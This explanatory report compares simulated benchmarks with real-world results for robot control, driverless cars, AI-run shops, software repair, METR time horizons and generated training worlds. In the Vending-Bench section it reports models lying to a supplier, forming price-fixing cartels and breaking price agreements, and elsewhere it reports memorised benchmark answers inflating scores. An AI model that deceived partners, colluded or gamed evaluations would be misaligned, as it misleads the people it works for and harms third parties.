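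Its successes were slow, taking about five hours per job. Fable 5.2 used 38% of its actions for programming and handling files, partly to process camera images so it could see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote no programs in the full jobs and sent movement commands almost the whole time.

The test also divided the jobs into 80 separate steps, each starting from a correct state. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these steps but only two of the 16 whole jobs. 新浪科技 attributes the difference to errors that carry over from one step to the next, as when loosely packed coffee ruins the next stage. Such errors surely matter, but a gap this size would appear even without them. Jobs average five steps, so if each step had an independent 48.75% chance of success, the model would complete a whole job 0.4875⁵, or 2.8%, of the time, and could expect to finish fewer than one of the 16. Opus 5.5 did a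 little better, perhaps because the easy steps were concentrated in a few jobs.

In their one comparison with reality, the designers ran the same programs on a simulated robot and a real one in matching scenes. GPT-6 Astra had written the programs to pour water, wipe a whiteboard and lift a trash bag, and had debugged them in simulation. The real robot succeeded 85.6% of the time, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is good evidence that a language model can develop a short skill in a simulator that also works on a real robot. The comparison can't show whether a high score on a five-step job would carry over, since losing 13 points at every step would add up.

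Models that behave safely in writing can also fail to do so when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to normal use. But relying on the written test would have meant badly overestimating the robot's safety.

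### General ability or training for robots?

The improvement since 2025 may be a side effect of skills that models gained from programming and other digital work. Or AI companies may have started training their models to control robots, in which case the scores would be weaker evidence of general ability.

Anthropic's experiments favor the first explanation for models released up to mid-2026. Ilie and colleagues write that the progress in Project Fetch did not come from a concerted effort to improve robotics, and Berman and colleagues describe their results as what a chat model can do "with no robotics training". Anthropic is reporting on its own models, but it is also in a position to know how they were trained.

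Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between robot ratings and average results on 13 programming benchmarks. One would expect this if models control robots by writing code, but one would expect roughly the same if newer models were better at everything. The correlation alone therefore can't show that programming skill causes the higher robot ratings.

The two newest leaders control robots better than their programming results predict. Playground drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190. By the rating formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring a given rival were about nine times what its programming results predicted, and Fable 5.2's were about three times. Taking general intelligence scores into account barely changed this. Larger gains in programming also didn't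 always bring larger gains in robot control. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average programming percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose 317 points.

Playground believes that the companies are fine-tuning models for robot use, though it concedes that public results can't identify the cause. A third possibility is that the models got better at understanding space for other reasons. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots to its skill at 3D modeling, shown by its designs for a house and a car transmission. Programming tests would barely show such an improvement. But the red X that multiplied Mythos Preview's success rate by five only helped it locate things, so a model that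 could locate things unaided might improve just as suddenly without any practice on robots.

On the other hand, OpenAI is interested enough in robot control that it may well train its models for it. It employs robotics staff, one of whom, Thijs Simonian, had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm soon after the model's release. OpenAI's president also publicly praised GPT-6.2 Astra's results on XDOF's robots.

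Most of the improvement up to the summer was probably a side effect of general progress, but the jump in November probably had a more specific cause, either spatial skill or robot training. The cause matters for predicting what comes next, because spatial skill should help with almost any machine, while training may help mainly with the arms and tasks that companies practiced on. Testers could find out which it was by giving GPT-6.2 Astra a robot with an unusual body that no company could have used in training, and seeing whether it kept its lead.

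## Self-driving cars: recorded drives, simulators and public roads

Driving provides unusually good evidence of what a policy developed partly in a simulator can do outside it. Developers train and test driving software heavily in simulation, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, whereas tests of real robot arms usually consist of a few hundred trials. American regulators also require the taxis' operators to report crashes.

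### Three ways to test a driving policy

The cheapest method uses recordings of people driving. At each moment, the policy receives the recorded situation and outputs a path, and a program measures how far that path is from the one the person took. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the policy's output never affects what happens next.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives a simulated car, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark based on recorded drives, describes two versions. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. In the reactive version, a simple program controls the other vehicles so that they respond to the tested car.

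Developers can also test on public roads. Only this method exposes a car to everything that can go wrong, but serious crashes are so rare that a car has to travel millions of miles before its record is good evidence of its safety.

### How small steering errors add up

Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 10 meters per second (22 miles per hour), and its policy turns it half a degree too far to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each prediction starts from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane. After one second, the predicted path is 4.4 centimeters from the recorded one, and this error stays the same however long the recording lasts.

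When the policy actually drives, each second begins where the last one ended, with the car already pointing left. Half a degree is 0.0087 radians, so after t seconds the car's distance from the middle of the lane is about

½ × 10 × 0.0087 × t² = 0.044 × t² meters

The car is 1.1 meters from the middle after 5 seconds and 4.4 meters after 10, which puts it in the next lane or off the road. Another policy whose errors are the same size but alternate between left and right has the same open-loop error, yet its car is only 44 centimeters from the middle after 10 seconds.

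Both calculations assume that the policy never corrects its position. A person who drifted would steer back, but people seldom drift far, so recordings contain few corrections for a policy to learn from. The errors compound much as they do in the simulation lemma, except that here they come from the policy rather than the simulator.

### Accurate predictions and bad driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. They measured each model's open-loop error on recorded drives, then had each model attempt 25 trips. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the Pearson correlation between low error and successful trips was only 0.39 in a town and weather not used in training.

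Disturbing the recorded driver's steering, so that the data included recoveries, raised the correlation to 0.54. Adding images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side image looks as if the car were pointing the wrong way, so these images tested whether the model would steer back.

Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single bad turn can cause a crash while barely changing the average error over thousands of images.

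In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop tests can even favor opposite policies. They used nuPlan, which has 1,300 hours of real driving and tests planners in 15-second scenarios. The open-loop score depends on how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers progress, comfort, speed and safety margins, and usually drops to zero for a scenario in which the planner causes a collision. All scores run from 0 to 100.

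| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Neural network | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Neural network | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Neural network | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with simulation of 15 possible plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
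| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed plus a learned long-range forecast | 84 | 93 | 92 |

For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop scores and the scores in reactive traffic is -0.77. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although its only inputs were its own recent movement and the center line of its lane. It could predict where a person would usually drive, but it could not brake for a stopped truck because it received no information about other vehicles.

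IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old. It follows the center line and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. The constant a controls how hard the car accelerates, and δ controls how its acceleration falls as it nears the target speed. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term reaches 1 and the car begins to slow down. This rule beat every neural network in the closed-loop tests.

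The planner PDM-Hybrid shows how a developer can raise a score without improving the driving. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and adjusts only the later part, which the simulated car never follows. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the open-loop and closed-loop scores.

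The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic because the simulated vehicles around it use nearly the same rule. That can't be the main reason for its success, since it did just as well with replayed traffic. But PDM-Closed chose its plans with a scoring rule much like the benchmark's, and nuPlan gave every planner the other vehicles' exact positions. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed outscored a replay of the human driver's own path, which scored 80. This is hardly evidence that it drives better than people, because the simulated car sometimes strayed from the path it was replaying, and PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes.

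### How Waymo combines simulation with real driving

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has used simulation extensively for a decade. By July 2019 it had driven 10 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019). Its engineers often take a situation and vary the number or speed of the vehicles in it, which The Drive's *Waymo Simulations Let Self-Driving Cars Rack Up 8 Million Virtual Miles* calls "fuzzing". They also test software changes in simulation before adopting them, according to Waymo's *Off road but not offline* (2020).

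Recordings supply many of the situations, but Waymo (2026) considers replaying them insufficient because recorded traffic does not react to the tested car. In its closed-loop simulator, other road users do react, which also lets the company train its policy by reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes three systems that share one underlying AI model: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that looks for weaknesses in its driving.

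In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a learned world model for simulating driving. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, to produce lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, the behavior of other road users or the weather. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because there is no recording of the view from there. The world model can generate those missing views, as well as events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

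Invented scenes are useful only if they behave like real ones. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), a critic asks where the "ground truth" is. Waabi, another developer, addresses this by comparing real drives with paired simulated ones, and calculates that its simulator is 99.7% realistic. Waymo cites internal benchmarks but has published no similar figure. Waabi's method can check only situations that someone has actually driven, so it can't show whether a simulated tornado is accurate.

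### The record on the road

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
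| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The difference is far too large to be chance. At human drivers' crash rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had about three. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and there are still too few miles to compare deaths separately. The human figure for all injuries also includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo's staff can advise cars remotely in confusing situations, so the safety record reflects their help as well as the software.

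Waymo made this comparison itself, using a method its researchers published in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate rates for competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

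### Faults that testing did not prevent

Three recalls show what Waymo still had to learn from the road. One involved software released in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on to avoid blocking the bus, while children might still be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo found the first known case in September through monitoring on the road. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

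Flooding led to another recall. On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had detected the water, so its mistake was to keep driving. Waymo's examples of its world model in February had included a flooded suburban street with floating furniture, but the recall report doesn't mention simulation, so it is unclear from the report whether Waymo had tested a similar case. Waymo's immediate response was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

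In April and May, Waymo cars also drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them on one day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognize the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and began to resume it on June 25 with new software. These incidents would not affect the crash comparison, which excludes freeways.

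School buses and roadworks are ordinary. A simulator can include thousands of them and still miss the combination of events that leads a new version of the driving software to make a bad decision.

### Why driverless cars took longer than expected

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous ride-hailing vehicle in commercial operation in 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

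Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. It reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. Ford stopped funding its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020. Forecasts of a first service were therefore a few years too early, and forecasts of mass use were wrong by much more. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions.

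Rare events caused part of the delay, because developers had to prepare for them and because proving that a car can handle them takes so long. If human drivers have r serious crashes per mile, the chance of driving m miles at the same rate without one is e^(−rm), which falls below 5% when rm is about 3. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, this means driving about 14 million miles without one. Waymo had driven 10 million by July 2019, so even a record with no serious crashes would not have been enough. Each major change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

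Other causes had less to do with missing test cases. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't simply try again after a mistake. Waymo benefits if customers and regulators believe there is no shortcut, but driving errors can do serious harm. Money and public trust mattered too. In 2023, a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Such accidents are rare, but when California suspended Cruise's permits, it also accused the company of withholding information about this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

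Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Rare events and the need to prove safety probably account for much of the wait before 2020. They explain less of the slow spread afterwards, when a working service existed but companies still needed permits, vehicles and money for each new city.

Simulated mileage would have been a poor guide to when Waymo's public service would open. The Drive reports that Waymo's software covered 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016 alone. The service opened four years later, and by mid-2026 Waymo's cars had covered less than a ninth of that distance on roads without a driver. Simulation became valuable because Waymo kept correcting it with data from the road and used it to practice situations too dangerous or unusual to wait for.

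Waymo's policy drives taxis very well in the places the company has chosen, but it can only drive. A teenager can learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, and can also load the luggage, comfort a sick passenger or take a different job. Waymo's record is strong evidence that developers can make a simulator useful for one demanding physical task when they have a large fleet to check it against.

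## Simulated shops and software jobs compared with real ones

Waymo needed a large fleet of cars to find out where its simulator was wrong. Developers of AI for desk jobs might hope to avoid that expense, because they can test a model with the same emails, files and programs an employee would use. Two simulated jobs, running a small shop and repairing software, have real counterparts close enough to test whether that hope is justified.

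### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Andon Labs makes Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model in the current version manages stock, prices, supplier negotiations and daily fees for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. The work takes many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so a model can fail by losing track of what it was doing.

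The best models make money, though much less than they could. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in a year. In a test it published in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 might have earned more without competitors.

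In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar job with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the model's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack.

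Claudius lost money. It repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented a Venmo payment account, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. On April 1 it insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent the building's security staff panicked messages. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their cost.

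A model could set bad prices in a simulator too, but the tungsten sales happened when customers discovered they could bargain with the shopkeeper. Simulated customers who only decide whether to buy at a given price would never have exposed this weakness. Claudius may have had unusually difficult customers, though, because employees of an AI company probably enjoy testing a chatbot's limits more than ordinary shoppers do.

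The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, software for keeping customer records and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business added machines in New York and London. Sales were small, at $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two*, which also cites about 80% fewer discounts after the chief executive agent was added. The Decoder reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued.

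In another experiment, in a newspaper's offices, the AI ruined the business despite having a chief executive. Starting with $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism contrasts this with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, but Opus 4.6 was a newer model, so the contrast doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real performance. Andon Labs has since given agents other real shops to manage. One agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, but that figure is impossible to interpret without knowing the costs.

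These results don't allow a correlation like those for robot arms. Each real shop was a single run, and Anthropic kept changing Claudius's tools, so better tools may account for as much of the improvement as better models. Andon Labs also drew on the real shops when it designed Vending-Bench 2, which includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model.

The simulation also reveals behavior that can't be seen in a profit figure. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. A real shopkeeper who fixed prices could end up in court, but a simulated one faces that risk only if the designer adds it.

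### SWE-bench Verified

Software repair should be easier to test realistically. Researchers built SWE-bench from faults that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code, then tries to fix the fault. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in programming.

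By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used another name failed. Another problem description covered only one fault, but its tests also checked whether two others had been fixed.

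About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model could not pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best result. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that should have been almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested three companies' models and found that each could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

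Because bad tests lowered scores and memorized answers raised them, nobody could tell how much of an increase came from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Even a perfect test leaves out the maintainers, who look after an open-source project and decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

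Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the fault. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of the 95 problems (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

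The comparison was unfair to the models in one respect, because they could not revise a change after hearing objections, as programmers usually can. METR thinks better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. The study also predates the models of 2026, so it is good evidence that test scores exaggerated models' usefulness, but it does not show how much they exaggerate it now.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, designed FrontierCode around the maintainer's standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark runs hidden tests and also grades code against a maintainer's guide, which covers style, the project's conventions and whether the model changed more than it needed to. Cognition says bad code passes 81% less often than in SWE-Bench Pro. In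 *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI says there is too little information to judge that version's quality.

FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. That doesn't make it half as good as a human programmer, because humans probably wouldn't score 100% either. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human work that their projects had already accepted, and FrontierCode uses harder problems. The score is also a prediction of what maintainers would decide, based on criteria they wrote beforehand.

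### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for the 50% time horizon, a measure that forecasters use to estimate when AGI will arrive. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In terms of odds, the curve is

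odds of success = (h/t)^b

where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the human time for the task, and b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. The odds are even for a 4-hour task and 4 to 1 for a 1-hour task, which is an 80% chance. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour. For a 16-hour task, its chance is only 20%.

Horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. GPT-2 (2019) could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) could complete tasks that took them two to three hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

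A forecaster can extend the trend by choosing a target horizon H and a doubling time d:

time needed = d × log₂(H/h)

The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The target is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

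| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 15 months | 34 months |
| 12 hours | 11 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 9 months |

The same measurement therefore fits dates from June 2026 to the end of 2028. Forecasting AGI also requires deciding what horizon would count. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, takes growth of about tenfold a year to suggest a median of three years until AGI. Others argue that an AGI could do tasks of any length, so growth would have to speed up at some point, but there is little data on when.

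Extrapolating the trend has still been more accurate than some experts' cautious forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had raised the record from 5 hours to an estimated 12, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low.

### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models well, and by May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), assessed abilities relevant to AI research. The new tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving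 exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the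 human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unusually tidy. METR acknowledges that they come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and that the human times are those of a newcomer, who takes longer than someone familiar with the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how models perform at real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extends METR's results to estimate that the leading model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that models there reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models gives ratios of 33 and 41.

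Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfill, an objection Naam discusses. In the example with a 4-hour horizon, suppose 15% of requests are impossible. The model then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls from an hour to 15 minutes. If 19% are impossible, it falls to 3 minutes. An 80% horizon from real work can therefore be very short even if the model can do most long tasks. But someone who wants to hand over a job still has to deal with the impossible requests, and the model may not notice that they are impossible.

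### Can developers simulate office work?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than other professions. Computer programs and Lean proofs follow exact rules, as Go does, so skills a model learns in training carry over to real problems. But most office work involves other people and events beyond the computer, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

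Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, announced in 2025 that it would build environments covering everything people do in computer-based jobs. Its founders include Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus' question about general AI. The environments would include long tasks without clear criteria for success, cooperation with colleagues, and interruptions that force a change of plan. If such environments can be built, the lack of good simulated offices is temporary.

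Simulated benchmarks are a more plausible roadmap to artificial general intelligence now than they would have been a few years ago, because one language model can play an impatient client or a colleague who forgot to attach a file, and another can grade the work against an expert's instructions. The simulation may not have to be exact, since robots learned to walk on real floors by practicing on thousands of inaccurate simulated ones.

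Some models already do fairly well in simulated offices. ORGWorld tests whether they can complete a nine-hour workday of changing responsibilities while following an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

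Real office tasks have given less encouraging results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks and scoring differ from ORGWorld's, so comparing the results can't show how much worse a model performs in a real office than in a simulated one.

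They do suggest that Lee puts too much weight on dealing with other people. Designing a graphic, planning a study and scoring a philosophical argument don't require negotiating with anyone, yet models fell short of people at all three. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reached a similar conclusion with a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and explicitly excludes dealing with people. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind human experts in important parts of many tasks.

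No program can reliably tell good work from bad on these tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and simulating a whole office, including the colleagues, doesn't provide one. METR's maintainers found the same problem in programming, where half of the code that passed the tests was not good enough for them. Lee's account of programming is therefore a little too simple, though his main point about practice holds, since models improved fastest at the part of the job that a computer could check.

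Part of the improvement was large enough to matter outside the tests. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results can be checked, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

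Simulated workplaces could help with office work if their builders find good enough graders, which FrontierCode attempts for software with guides from maintainers. A clear score isn't enough. Vending-Bench has one, and Claude Fable 5 pursued it by lying to a supplier and fixing prices. Training a model on profit alone would reinforce both habits. To test whether training in a simulated office works, a company could give the same real job to two copies of a model, one trained there and one not, with supervisors who don't know which is which.

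## Generated worlds and training on many environments

Mechanize hopes to teach AI office work by simulating many kinds of it. DeepMind has been developing a similar approach for virtual worlds since at least 2021. To keep simulated tasks from being narrow and fixed, developers generate a wide variety of them and keep changing them as the agent improves. Procgen generated new levels for its games, but each game's goal stayed the same. DeepMind also varies the goals and rules of its worlds, and the newest worlds come from a neural network that turns a written description into a world an agent can explore.

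### XLand

XLand is a virtual world of ramps, platforms and colored objects in which a program generates the games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a landscape, a goal for every player and policies for the other players. The goals combine simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. Each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step at which it meets its goal.

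An agent learns little from most randomly generated tasks. If it never scores, there is nothing to reinforce, and if it always scores, there is little left to learn. The program therefore tried each new task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acted at random. With settings that the paper gives as examples, the agent trained on a task only if:

- it never scored more than 450 points, so it had not already mastered the task;
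- it beat the random policy by at least 2 points every time, so the task was not hopeless;
- the random policy averaged less than 5 points, so luck was not enough.

As the agent improved, some tasks became too easy for it and others became feasible. Without anyone scheduling it, the agent's opponents also became stronger and its games more competitive.

The team then tested the final agent on 11,746 held-out tasks. It scored at least one point out of 900 in 95% of them, including every task in which scoring was possible. That is a low bar, so a better indication is its average of 585 points, at least 65% of the maximum possible, on 42 hand-designed tasks. These included capture the flag, which the agent had never played. The choice of training tasks mattered a great deal. When Stooke and colleagues removed the selection step from a simplified version of their system, its score on the harder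 tasks fell by about 65%.

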